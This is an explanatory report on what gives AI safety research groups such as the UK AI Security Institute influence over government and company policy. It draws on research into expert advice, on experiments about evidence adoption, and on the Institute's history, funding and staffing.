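# What determines the policy influence of AI safety research groups inside governments and AI companies

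## What are these groups, and what would count as influence?

AI safety research groups are units and panels that belong to or advise a company or government and study the risks of artificial intelligence. They test what AI systems can do, look for ways the systems fail or help people do harm, and report to someone, such as a chief executive, board or minister, who decides how to respond. Some of these groups have changed a company's rules or a government's plans. Employers have ignored others, renamed them or closed them down. Explaining the difference requires a clear idea of what these groups are and what would count as influence.

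### The groups

Some of these groups work inside the companies that build AI. OpenAI set up a Preparedness team in 2023 to track whether its models were becoming able to contribute to a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. Other company groups, often called responsible AI teams, work on the fairness, privacy or transparency of products already on sale.

Governments also have their own AI safety research groups. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a directorate of the country's science department. It tests the most powerful AI models before their developers release them, and its stated aims include influencing how companies develop AI and shaping policy around the world.

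Advisory bodies are further removed from policymaking. At a summit in Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, thirty jurisdictions commissioned an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as chair. The report was meant to summarise existing research without making policy recommendations. AISI ran the project, so advisory panels and government institutes are not always clearly separate.

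The government institutes are the newest of these groups, and they resemble one another more than company teams do. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compares those that the UK, the United States and Japan established in 2023 and 2024. All three were technical bodies within government, inside or beneath a ministry. The American institute, for example, hired Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training chatbots on human feedback. The institutes concentrated on the safety of advanced models and left most other AI policy to other departments. They had no regulatory powers, so they could test a model and publish the results but could not order a company to change it.

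Araujo and colleagues regard the institutes' lack of power as mostly an advantage, because it kept them small, quick and out of political fights. They also give the opposing case, that an agency with both experts and authority might write better rules. The European Union took this approach with its AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a comparison published the same year by the Centre for Future Generations, treats the Office as an outlier for that reason. It also notes that the Office still had no head for its AI safety unit more than a hundred days after the Office's launch. The British and American institutes had recruited well-known researchers in less time.

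These descriptions cover 2024, and Araujo and colleagues call theirs a simplified snapshot. Only the UK had then published substantial work on specific evaluations, meaning structured tests of what a model can do, tends to do, or will do if a user pushes it. The American institute had about a dozen staff and $10 million. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from its name as the British institute had four months earlier. By October 2026, *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described AISI as on a delicate path while calls for regulation grew louder. Such calls change the situation of a body without regulatory powers.

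### Policy and influence

Almost everything these groups produce is a finding or a piece of advice, which somebody else has to turn into a decision. Araujo and colleagues say that evaluations are promising because a pass or a fail should lead to an action set in advance, but someone with authority still has to take that action.

In this report, policy means a binding or standing decision: a law, a government programme, a company's safety rules, or a choice to train or release a particular model. It excludes general statements, such as a speech about responsible innovation. The definition includes company decisions because some of the most important decisions about AI are made in companies. A developer can hold a model back for another month of testing, or release it with certain functions switched off, without any parliament voting on it, and the effect on the public may be larger than that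 of many laws. Companies' safety frameworks, which are written rules linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards, count as policy for the same reason.

Influence is the difference that a group makes to such a decision, compared with what the decision-maker would have done without the group. An invented example shows how far this can depart from the usual way of keeping score. A group sends a ministry ten recommendations, and the ministry adopts six. But four of those six were coming regardless: officials had already drafted two of them, and a treaty obliged the country to do the other two. The sum is

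influence = recommendations adopted − recommendations the ministry would have adopted anyway = 6 − 4 = 2.

The group's annual report will very likely say six.

Suppose the ministry adopts three of a second group's ten recommendations and had not already planned any of those three. The second group's success rate is half the first group's, but its influence is greater. An employer that judges its advisers by the share of their advice it accepts therefore gives them a reason to recommend what it already intends to do.

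Counting recommendations is crude in other ways. It gives a change to a form the same weight as a cancelled release. It also ignores timing. If the group's work leads the ministry to act this year instead of in three years, the difference may matter a great deal in a field that moves this fast. Counting also misses things that don't happen. If a company quietly drops a risky product after a conversation with its safety staff, there may be no adopted recommendation to count. The definition also doesn't cover whether the change was a good one, since a group can have plenty of influence and be wrong.

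### How decision-makers use research

Scholars of public policy distinguish three uses of research. Use is instrumental when the research changes a decision, as when tests find that a model gives real help with a cyberattack and the company delays release until it has fixed the problem. Use is conceptual when the research changes how people understand a problem, even if they have no decision to make at the time. For example, officials who had thought of AI risk as biased hiring software might start to think about loss of control as well, and draft a different bill years later. Use is symbolic when people cite the research to justify a decision they had already made.

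Carol Weiss, an American scholar of how governments use research, drew finer distinctions. In an article of 1979 she set out seven meanings of "use", and AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, a summary of the article, reports how little faith she had in the most obvious one, in which policymakers have a problem, commission a study and follow its findings. For that to work, she argued, a great deal has to come together:

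- There must be a well-defined decision, and people with the responsibility and jurisdiction to take it.
- The decision must depend at least partly on information, and somebody must have worked out which information.
- The research must supply it in terms that fit the choice at hand, with findings that are clear and well supported.
- The findings must arrive while the decision-makers are still wrestling with the issue, in a form they understand, and must not run against strong political interests.

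Weiss, who studied social science in the American government, thought this happened occasionally, and mostly on narrow, low-level decisions. The release of an AI model seems to meet some of her conditions better than welfare reform does, because there is a date, a product and usually an identifiable person who decides. It is much less certain whether the findings are clear and whether they run against strong interests.

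She thought research had most of its influence through what she called enlightenment, the slow spread of concepts and ways of thinking among people who may never have read the studies. This is close to what others call conceptual use. She was wary of how comforting this idea was, because bad generalisations spread in the same way as good ones, and sensational work can crowd out important work. She also listed less innocent uses. People who have already made up their minds use research as ammunition, and agencies fund it to deflect criticism or to borrow the prestige of well-known researchers.

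The political scientist Christina Boswell examines that last group of uses in *The Political Uses of Expert Knowledge* (2009). She starts by observing that governments keep commissioning research and then disregarding it, and that researchers employed inside ministries often complain that they have only marginal input into decisions. The common explanations for this disregard are that electoral pressure overrides the evidence, that officials lack the time or skill to absorb it, or that the research is too abstract to help. Boswell accepts that each is partly true, but none of them explains why the same governments keep paying for more research.

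Boswell answers that research has value to an organisation even when it doesn't change the organisation's policy. It can be legitimising: an agency that visibly employs experts looks competent, which strengthens its claim to money and jurisdiction. It can also be substantiating, when it lends authority to a particular position in a dispute with rivals. Both are forms of symbolic use. (Boswell defines "instrumental" use more broadly than the definition above, so that it includes conceptual use.) *The Political Functions of Expert Knowledge*, an earlier article (Boswell 2008), proposes signs that might distinguish the uses.

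| | Instrumental | Legitimising | Substantiating |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the research covers | Follows the organisation's performance targets | Fits its policy goals only loosely | Follows the lines of dispute |
| Decision-makers' interest | Intensive, and they take up the findings | Loose ties with the research unit | Some exchange with the research unit |
| Publicity | No obvious interest in it | Clear interest in wide publicity | Selective, aimed at relevant policymakers |

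Boswell also expects organisations that depend on the results of their actions to tend towards instrumental use, and those that depend on what they say and decide to tend towards legitimising use. She expects substantiating use in contested fields where opponents accept evidence as a way of settling the matter. An AI company plausibly fits all three descriptions, because it needs its products to work, needs regulators and customers to think it responsible, and has arguments to win about how dangerous its technology is. The same safety team could serve all three needs.

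The signs call for caution because Boswell developed them for immigration policy in the European Commission. She chose that case because symbolic use was likely there, and she presents it as a first test of plausibility. The row on publicity needs particular care with government institutes, which publish partly because other researchers need their methods. Still, the public record probably overstates symbolic use and understates instrumental use, because an organisation that uses research for show will publicise that use, while one that uses it to make decisions has no special reason to.

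### Evidence of influence

Claims that a group "shaped" a policy can rest on evidence of very different strength. The weakest evidence is that someone cited the group in a law's preamble, a minister's speech or a company's release notes. Evidence that the decision-makers consulted the group before they decided is somewhat stronger. Evidence that the decision changed is stronger still, such as a draft that was rewritten after the group's advice or a release date that moved once the test results came in. The strongest evidence also shows that the change was still in force after the next product cycle, reorganisation or election.

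This is a ranking of evidence, and a group needn't pass through every level in turn. A team can change a decision without ever being credited for it, and a document can look impressive but establish little. On 30 November 2026, AISI posted a letter from its directors, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Its existence shows that they addressed him, but we would need other evidence to show that he had sought their view or did anything differently because of it.

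Influence is hard to establish, largely because of secrecy. Companies make release decisions in private and protect details of their models as trade secrets, and ministers rarely publish the advice they receive. Araujo and colleagues mention press reports, which AISI denied, that developers had failed to give it the access it wanted. Outsiders who can't confirm whether a test took place as planned are unlikely to find out whether it changed the product.

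Even when a decision is public, it usually has several causes. In October 2026 the UK government announced another £120 million for AISI. techUK, the technology industry's trade body, had asked for more AISI funding in its submission before the budget, and its *Budget Bytes* (2026) called the money "a welcome win". The submission may have helped, but The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that governments had been under pressure to act for months because of security incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. It also reports that two days before the announcement, organisations around the world had shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. The shutdown probably came too late to explain much of a budget already in preparation, but the earlier incidents could explain a lot of it, and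 so could AISI's own reputation. It is hard to believe that the government would have provided no new money without techUK's submission, though it might have provided less.

A safety research group and the company or ministry that employs it both benefit from saying that the group's advice made a difference, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if one of them stood to lose by saying so. The group finds it easier to recruit and to defend its budget, and the employer looks responsible for listening to its safety experts. Stronger evidence comes from admissions that embarrass the speaker and documents written before anyone knew how things would turn out. Comparisons between similar organisations with and without a given kind of adviser also help, as do experiments that assign advice at random, but both are rare for decisions as few and as secret as the release of a frontier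 model (one at or near the highest level of capability of its time).

### Four proposed explanations

Four factors may explain why some groups have more influence than others. The first is access, meaning regular and timely contact with the people who make the decision. The second is organisational position, meaning where a group sits in the hierarchy, whom it reports to, and whether it holds a decision right, which is formal authority to approve, delay or stop something. The third is the quality of the group's methods, on the view that decision-makers will act on measurements that are valid, repeatable and tied to agreed thresholds. The fourth is institutional space, meaning how far mandate, budget, law and political priorities allow a group to raise a problem and have somebody act on it. The four are hard to separate in practice, since a minister who takes an interest in a group may give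 it access, a better position, research money and political cover at the same time.

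## What has research on expert advice found about who gets heard?

Governments took expert advice on nuclear weapons, whaling and the ozone layer long before they took it on AI. Political scientists have developed theories, mostly from case histories, about why governments followed some of that advice. More recently, economists have measured what local governments do after they receive research findings.

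### Uncertainty and agreement

The American political scientist Peter Haas asked how governments decide what they want when they don't understand the problem. His answer, in *Introduction: Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (Haas, 1992), was that they turn to what he called epistemic communities. These are networks of professionals with recognised expertise in a subject and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy. The members may come from different disciplines, but they share:

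- values that give them a reason to act;
- beliefs about what causes the problem, and so about which policies would help;
- criteria for judging whether a piece of knowledge is valid;
- a common policy enterprise, meaning a set of practices that they direct at the problem in the belief that people will be better off.

A community of specialists gains influence when leaders face a problem whose consequences they can only partly estimate, or whose outcome depends on what other states do. Raw data is little help to them, so they turn to specialists who can explain how a physical or social process works and what would follow from interfering with it. Leaders also delegate responsibility to these specialists. Once the specialists hold posts in ministries and international secretariats, their view of the problem becomes part of how those institutions routinely work. Specialists can also lose such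 positions, as they did when the US Congress closed its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995.

In Haas's account, experts have influence when leaders are uncertain and the experts agree. If the experts are divided too, a minister can pick whichever expert suits her. A safety research group should therefore have most influence when ministers or executives have not yet formed a view on a new capability, and when researchers inside and outside the group interpret the evidence in the same way. AI often meets the first condition. The second is harder to meet because it requires agreement on what counts as valid knowledge, and a field whose tests are still new may not have reached it. On Haas's account, better methods should bring influence by making agreement easier.

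Haas's fellow contributors to the journal issue compared countries with and without an active expert community, and compared the same country's policymakers at different times. On arms control, whaling, ozone and trade in services, they found that experts had framed the issue early and so affected the negotiations that followed. John Ikenberry's study of the economists behind the Anglo-American economic settlement after the Second World War found a limit to the theory, because those experts could agree only in areas removed from "the political whirl". Haas concluded that expert networks affect the form of particular policies, but that how far states follow the experts' preferences depends strongly on the distribution of power. On this view, a safety group might write most of a testing rule but have little influence over whether there is one.

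The evidence for the theory of epistemic communities is narrower than the theory's reputation suggests. Cross observed in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (2013) that most of the research had looked at groups of scientists and at single cases. Even when a single case shows that experts agreed and a government then acted, we don't learn how often experts agreed and nobody acted. Without knowing that, it is hard to tell how much agreement among experts makes government action more likely.

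### Timing

John Kingdon, another American political scientist, put more weight on timing. He built on the 1972 "garbage can" model of organisations. In that model, problems, solutions and people with the power to decide exist independently and combine in ways that are hard to predict. A solution may be around before anyone has found a problem for it to solve, and managers may be looking for something to decide, as Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) recounts.

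Kingdon's 1984 book, *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, describes three streams in policymaking. In the problem stream, people come to see a situation as something that needs attention. In the policy stream, specialists work on proposals. The politics stream includes elections, changes of government and the public mood. A proposal has its chance when the three streams meet in a policy window, which is often brief, and someone has to be there to join them.

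In a chapter on current research in this tradition, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis say that Kingdon's framework is meant for conditions of ambiguity, when there is more than one way to think about the same problem. This differs from the difficulty Haas described. A government could know everything that tests can reveal about a model and still not have decided whether to treat it as a matter of national security, consumer protection or industrial competitiveness.

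Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) conclude that a solution may have to exist before anyone powerful wants it, because attention often moves to another problem before officials can consider options from scratch. They add that most opportunities for policy change pass before anyone uses them.

If Kingdon is right, a safety group's influence should come in bursts. A proposal may sit unread for two years, then become law within weeks of an incident, although the work behind it hasn't improved. The groups that benefit would be those with a draft ready and somebody to promote it. AI companies offer more predictable windows, since every planned release forces a decision by a certain date. But timing also makes credit harder to assign. After a serious incident a government would probably have done something anyway, so the group's influence is only the difference between its proposal and what the government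 would have done instead.

Kingdon's account is easy to fit to any law that has passed, because somebody must have seen a problem, had a solution and found the votes. *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach*, a review of the large literature that followed his book, found that most empirical applications engaged only superficially with wider policy theory. In a demanding test, researchers would identify open policy windows in advance and count the cases in which a well-prepared group still got nothing. Kingdon was also mainly concerned with how issues get onto the agenda, and an issue can get there without leading to a decision.

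### Credibility, relevance and fairness

Haas and Kingdon wrote mostly about the circumstances in which leaders take advice. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2003) focuses more on the advice itself and the institutions that produce it. It argues that efforts to put science to use are more likely to work when they make information salient, credible and legitimate at the same time. Information is salient if it is relevant to a decision somebody has to make, credible if its users think it is technically sound, and legitimate if the people it affects think the process behind it was fair and unbiased.

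In a companion paper on water management in the United States, international agricultural research, El Niño forecasting and North Atlantic fisheries, Cash and colleagues examined thresholds and trade-offs among the three qualities. A threshold means that advice may fail if it is too weak on one quality, however strong it is on the others. A trade-off means that improving one quality damages another. For instance, an AI company's own safety team gives relevant advice because it knows which decisions are coming and can test a model before anyone else, but outsiders may doubt its impartiality because it is part of the company. A university group is likely to seem more impartial but to give less relevant advice, because it lacks that knowledge and early access.

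This research suggests that a safety group should work on its weakest quality. More rigorous tests won't help much if the company's managers think the group is hostile to the product or get its reports after the release.

This advice is sensible but hard to refute, because when a recommendation fails, you can nearly always find someone who thought it irrelevant or unfair. People who stand to lose from a recommendation also have a reason to call it biased, so a group's lack of legitimacy may be a result of opposition as much as a cause of failure. Cash and colleagues noted in 2003 that there was little systematic research on how to build such institutions.

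### What the interview and survey literature adds

Studies repeatedly find that contact with researchers and research that arrives in time are among the things that help policymakers use research. *A systematic review of barriers to and facilitators of the use of evidence by policymakers* (Oliver, Innvar and colleagues, 2014) searched for studies of what helps or hinders that use, from July 2000 to September 2012. It found 145 papers from around the world, on subjects from health and criminal justice to transport and conservation, according to the reviewers' summary, LSE's *How to get policymakers to use more evidence* (2014).

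These studies support the idea that access matters, though less strongly than their number suggests. Oliver and colleagues found that few of them clearly defined policy, evidence or policymaker, and that data on how policy processes work were scarce. Counting how often studies mention a factor doesn't show how much difference it makes. Officials who say they would use more research if they knew more researchers may be right, but they may also say so out of politeness to the researcher asking. Causation could also run the other way, since a minister who already wants to act on a subject will seek out the people who study it.

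### Telling mayors about research

Experiments can deal with that last problem. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with officials from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities.

In the first experiment, 764 officials, mostly mayors, estimated how much an early childhood programme would raise test scores in their own municipality. They could then bid for the results of a real evaluation, using tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. They offered the equivalent of about $36 on average. Those who bought a result moved their estimate about a third of the way towards it, although roughly a quarter of participants didn't move at all.

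The officials gave more weight to larger studies, but by less than statistical theory recommends. Under some simplifying assumptions, a reader who updates correctly should weight two studies so that

Π₁ / Π₂ = n₁ / n₂,

where n is a study's sample size and Π is the weight on the study divided by the weight on the reader's earlier belief. The Colombian study was 10.9 times as large as the Jamaican one, yet the ratio of the officials' weights was only 1.8. For a pair of American studies the figures were 37.9 and 5.4. The officials gave too little weight to the large studies, too much to the small ones, or both. If ministers and executives react in the same way to tests of AI models, better measurement will help a safety group, but by less than the improvement deserves.

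The second experiment tested whether information changes policy. At a convention for newly elected and re-elected mayors in 2016, Hjort and colleagues chose 881 of 1,818 mayors at random and invited them to a 45-minute session on reminder letters to taxpayers. A local instructor showed a template and described the trials in which such letters had increased payment. Of those invited, 37.9% attended. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who didn't know which mayors had been invited telephoned the municipalities and reached somebody in 81% of them. In the control group, 31.7% of respondents said their municipality sent reminders. Attending the session raised that probability by 10.3 percentage points.

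That figure is the effect of attending. Its standard error is 5.3 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly zero to 21 points. Averaged over everyone invited, the effect is about 4 points. The mayors who attended may also have been persuaded by something other than the research. Some may not have known that such letters existed, and others might have followed a bare recommendation from the same organisers. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. They also found that, more than a year later, mayors who had attended and their tax staff gave more accurate estimates of the letters' effect, which suggests that the mayors remembered the information and passed it on.

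### What cities did with their own experiments

*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) examines whether governments act on the results of their own trials, as they would if ignorance were the only obstacle. Between 2015 and 2019, thirty American cities ran 73 randomised trials with the Behavioural Insights Team, a "nudge unit" that uses behavioural science to improve official letters and emails so that, for example, more people pay a bill on time. City staff had helped design the trials and had dealt with legal and political objections beforehand. The nudge unit sent them a short, non-technical report at the end.

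Starting in March 2021, the researchers spent a year asking the departments what they had sent since. The cities had adopted a tested version in 20 of the 73 cases (27%).

| Feature of the trial | Adoption rate | Adoption rate |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Not positive and significant: 25% | Positive and significant: 30% |
| Size of the effect | Smallest third: 17% | Largest third: 38% |
| City population | Smaller cities: 22% | Larger cities: 32% |
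| City certified as "data-driven" | No: 24% | Yes: 30% |
| Original city staff | All had left: 19% | At least one remained: 33% |
| Letter or email | New for the trial: 12% | Already in use: 67% |

When DellaVigna and colleagues put these factors into one statistical model, only whether the city was already sending the letter before the trial was significant. Cities usually kept the trial's new wording if they had been sending the letter for years, but they usually stopped sending any version of it if they had created it for the trial.

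They explain the difference by splitting the cost of adoption, C, into two parts:

C = C₁ + C₂.

C₁ is the cost of sending any letter, including the staff time and the routine, and C₂ is the cost of deciding what it says. For a letter already in use, C₁ is close to zero. The researchers call the obstacle organisational inertia. Printing costs don't explain the gap between old and new letters, since it was almost the same for electronic messages. The general quality of a city's administration doesn't explain it either, since the gap also appeared between trials in the same city. But nobody had assigned trials at random to old and new letters, so some hidden difference could still contribute.

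Evidence had a weak effect overall but a strong one among letters already in use. Cities adopted the new version in nine of the ten trials with a significant positive result (90%) and in five of the other eleven (45%). The sample is small, but it suggests that evidence matters a good deal when a routine that can incorporate it already exists.

City officials gave a similar account when DellaVigna and colleagues asked what would most help them to adopt successful nudges. The officials said it would help most if decision-makers made adoption a priority, and they rated stronger evidence and reminders lowest. One official explained that if managers don't expect staff to do evaluation work, "it falls off their priority list".

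Outside experts were much worse at identifying the obstacle. The 118 people who forecast the results, mostly researchers, predicted an overall rate of 32%, which was close. But they expected the rate for old letters to be 11 percentage points higher than for new ones, and the true gap was 55 points. Forecasters who worked in government predicted a gap of 22 points. People with long experience of advising governments may therefore be wrong about why their advice succeeded, which is also a reason to be cautious about interviews on AI policy.

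The 27% leaves out some of the trials' effects. In 22% of cases, city staff said they had used similar wording elsewhere or gone on to run their own trials. This wider borrowing followed the strength of the evidence more closely, and it was no more common where the original letter had already been in use. The finding relies on officials' own reports, and DellaVigna and colleagues call the analysis exploratory, but the borrowing looks like conceptual use of research.

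### Why both results can be true

The Brazilian mayors seem to have acted on research from other places, while most American cities failed to act on research about their own residents, but the two studies measure different things. Hjort and colleagues compared mayors who had an invitation with mayors who didn't, so their 10 points are an estimate of influence. The 27% is the rate of uptake among cities that all had the evidence. If the mayors who attended started from the same base as the control group, about 42% of them were sending reminders a year or two later, which is still less than half.

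So a lack of information can be one obstacle among several. Mayors have to know about reminder letters to adopt them, but they also need an office that will send them out every year. The audience probably mattered too, because Brazilian mayors have considerable personal power over municipal policy, so the session reached people who could make the letters a priority. But seniority can't be the whole explanation, because having a department head involved in an American trial made no clear difference to adoption.

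DellaVigna and colleagues also reanalysed the Brazilian data. They estimated that the session persuaded roughly 42% of attending mayors to adopt the recommended practice where the municipality already sent a letter, and roughly 3% elsewhere. The 42% estimate is imprecise and a different model fits the data about as well, so they offer this only as a reasonable interpretation. They found a similar pattern in earlier research on trials funded by the American foreign aid agency. Innovations that used an existing distribution network were three times as likely to spread widely, though they may also have been cheaper.

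### From reminder letters to AI models

Reminder letters are cheap, and no powerful group loses when more people pay their taxes on time. Hjort and colleagues chose them partly because they were easy to introduce and not obviously sensitive. The nudge unit tried to test only what a city could plausibly adopt. Even under these conditions, the American cities obtained only about a third of the possible improvement, 0.89 percentage points out of 2.70. Delaying an AI model can cost its developer a great deal of money and let a competitor get ahead, so expecting safety groups to do better than 27% on such decisions would be optimistic.

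Neglect may be a smaller problem for AI safety research than it was for the nudge unit. The cities stopped sending letters largely because the letters were nobody's priority. A chief executive won't forget an upcoming release of the company's main product, and a serious safety finding about that product will probably reach somebody who can act. Opposition may be a much larger problem than it was for the nudge unit, though neither study measured it.

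The finding about routines is the most likely to carry over to AI safety research. A company that already tests every model against a written threshold before release is like a city that already sends a letter and only has to change its contents, because a new test result feeds into a decision the company already makes. A group that wants the company to set up a release process from nothing has a harder task. Safety research will therefore probably have the most effect where a rule already specifies who must consider it and when, and the quality of the evidence will probably matter most there too.

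DellaVigna and colleagues suspect that inertia affects companies too, because somebody still has to decide to act on a result, but they know of no comprehensive data. Results vary widely in the studies they list. None of the ten sites of an American car-rental firm adopted a pricing change that researchers had tested, while Indian textile plants were using 46% of the management practices that consultants had recommended nine years earlier. The evidence on what happens when somebody powerful objects is mainly case histories such as Ikenberry's, in which the economists could agree only on questions that were not politically contested.

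## How much does a direct line to ministers matter?

AISI's history is a useful test of whether access brings influence, because its forerunner reported to the British prime minister from the start. The American institute began in the same month as AISI, but inside a standards agency. Hjort and colleagues assigned their invitations to mayors at random, but neither country assigned access that way, so what the comparison shows depends largely on whether the access or the leader's interest in the subject came first.

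### From taskforce to institute

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government in Britain committed an initial £100 million to a Foundation Model Taskforce, named after general-purpose AI systems like the ones behind ChatGPT. In June ministers appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair, "reporting directly to the Prime Minister and Technology Secretary", according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. They modelled the taskforce on the COVID-19 Vaccine Taskforce and delegated authority to it so it could make decisions quickly.

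Hogarth, as chair, had the direct line, but the Taskforce's money and civil servants came through the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). A minister told the UK Parliament in September 2023 that Hogarth's researchers would work alongside a team of officials. Those officials answered to DSIT's permanent secretary, who was accountable for the spending. The minister also announced that Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the upcoming AI safety summit, would become the Taskforce's vice-chair to connect its work with the summit preparations.

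During the Bletchley summit that November, the government turned the Taskforce into AISI, and Hogarth stayed on as chair. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) said that the institute would not determine government regulation or be responsible for decisions to release models.

Company leaders also had access to Sunak. A New York Times report that The Indian Express carried in spring 2026 traces the institute to a 2023 Downing Street meeting between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled them telling him that AI was improving ever faster and that this would greatly affect national security, employment and the running of the state. The companies may therefore have shaped his view of the problem before his own researchers had tested anything.

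### What the access can explain

The summit agenda is the clearest case of a direct line helping. In a progress report two days before the summit, Hogarth (2023) described a research programme that the Taskforce would present on the first day. Clifford was working on both the summit and the Taskforce, and a team with only the usual departmental channels would probably have found it harder to get that slot. But presenting research to governments gives a team much less influence than deciding what they agree to.

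Being close to Downing Street also brought the Taskforce practical help. The prime minister's data science team worked with it on computing power, according to *Frontier AI Taskforce*, a set of extracts from the Taskforce's first progress report. Sunak himself announced the companies' promises to give the Taskforce access to their models.

Hogarth's access can't explain the original budget, because the government committed the £100 million two months before it appointed him. It may have helped in November 2023, when ministers promised to repeat the Taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year for the rest of the decade, provided that the institute could show it still needed the money. But Sunak might well have made the same promise if someone else had been chair, because he had already made AI safety one of his causes and had an obvious reason to announce something lasting at his own summit.

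The evidence on hiring is even weaker. Hogarth reported in October 2023 that the research team had tripled in capacity, and by 2026 AISI could pay up to £145,000 a year to staff below its senior leaders. The Taskforce's delegated authority and Sunak's backing plausibly made it easier to expand the team and offer high salaries, but any department that wanted to recruit from AI companies would have had to pay well.

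The most interesting change may be that the Taskforce's mission narrowed. In the September statement, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2023), the minister gave the Taskforce's teams three jobs: safety research, strengthening Britain's AI capability, and putting frontier AI to work in public services. By November the new institute had only the safety research, and DSIT kept the other two. Perhaps Hogarth and his researchers argued for that. Sunak may equally have wanted it from the start, since the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), as the group was by then called, said its mission of evaluating risk at the frontier came from him.

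The list of results includes no legislation. Three years after AISI's founding paper, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* set out new measures on AI without announcing a law on frontier models. This is poor evidence that access failed, because the founding paper gave AISI no role in deciding regulation, so AISI may never have asked for a law. It does suggest that a direct line is likely to help with things a prime minister can grant more or less alone, such as a summit slot, a post or a telephone call to a chief executive. A law also needs the agreement of other ministers, time in Parliament and enough votes.

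### Money and staff in the two countries

The American institute, now CAISI, belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Commerce Department. Its advice normally has to go through the agency's head and the commerce secretary before it reaches the president. It had around a dozen staff in 2024, when Araujo and colleagues compared the institutes, and The Indian Express reported that it would receive about $10 million in 2026.

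AISI had roughly 100 employees in spring 2026. That September, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO* announced the hiring of one of AISI's strategists and described AISI's growth "from dozens to hundreds of staff". That phrase comes from a short career summary, so the lower count is safer. An opinion piece in Mint put AISI's annual budget at about £66 million, or around $88 million at the exchange rate in the Indian Express article. This is nearly nine times the American figure.

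The totals published for AISI look inconsistent because they cover different things.

| Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| £100 million | Initial money for the Taskforce, April 2023 | UK government |
| £240 million | Government money for AISI in 2025 | Mint |
| £360 million | Government backing for AISI, as reported in spring 2026 | The Indian Express |
| £120 million | Additional money for AISI, October 2026 | The Straits Times |
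| £500 million | Frontier AI testing, cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, 2026 Budget | 10 Downing Street |

It is tempting to add the £240 million and the £120 million to get £360 million. But the £360 million figure appeared months before the government announced the £120 million. A likelier explanation is that it counts everything since 2023:

£100 million + £240 million = £340 million,

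which leaves £20 million for rounding or smaller grants. The official documents of 2023 and November 2026 give neither the £240 million nor the £360 million, so this remains a guess. If it is right, the October money brings the total to about £480 million. The £240 million would also last about three and a half years at £66 million a year, which is a normal length for a British spending settlement.

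The funding gap between the two countries fits the idea that a prime minister's interest brings money, but the countries differ in much more than their institutes' reporting lines. A budget is also a poor measure of influence over other decisions. Even with its larger budget, AISI depended on Washington's goodwill in October 2026. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, credited conversations with the US government for AISI's ability to test the latest models, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

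### When the leader goes

Access that depends on one leader can disappear with that leader. Sunak lost office in July 2024, and his AI adviser, Henry de Zoete, left Downing Street the same month. Yet the institute's funding grew under his Labour successor, Keir Starmer. One reason may be that people kept moving between AISI and the centre of government:

- Oliver Ilott, AISI's founding director, came from the prime minister's private office, according to the UK government's *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*. In August 2025 he took charge of AI at DSIT, with AISI among his responsibilities.
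- Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, became Starmer's AI adviser that same month. She kept her job at the institute, though Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* noted that it was no longer her sole focus.
- De Zoete had led the work on the Bletchley summit and on setting up AISI, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. He came back to DSIT as an adviser in March 2026 and became AISI's director in August, as UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported.
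- Nate Burnikell, who became chief strategy officer in August 2026, had been the Taskforce's head of safety. Before that he worked on a COVID-19 taskforce run jointly by Downing Street and the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Nate Burnikell*.

These moves gave AISI people who knew how decisions reach a prime minister and whom officials already knew. They also make influence harder to see. When Leung advised Starmer, outsiders could not tell whether she was giving AISI's view, her own, or the view he had appointed her to give.

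Leaders choose their advisers, so an appointment can reflect agreement that already exists. De Zoete's return under a Labour government is some evidence that not every appointment does. *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* (Trendall, 2026) describes de Zoete's years as an adviser to the Conservative minister Michael Gove and as digital director of the Vote Leave campaign. Labour had little political reason to bring him back, so his experience probably counted for more than his loyalties.

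The American institute had less protection of this kind. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, took the post under President Biden and resigned after the change of administration, according to THE AI's *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK’s AISI, Elected as Next Chair*. The institute carried on, so an organisation can survive the loss of a well-connected director.

### What decision-makers say about personal relationships

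Research on personal relationships in AI policy is thin. *Levers of Power in the Field of AI* (Mackenzie, Punj and colleagues, 2025) is sometimes cited for the view that such relationships are central to influence. It is based on a questionnaire, not interviews. The questionnaire was designed to take 15 minutes and was sent to 12 decision-makers in government, business, universities and civil society in North America and Europe. The paper presents the answers as portraits of fictional people, but includes only ten of the twelve promised portraits. Two of the ten are of people in government, a senator and a public servant working on AI policy, and none of the ten is identified as working at an AI safety institute.

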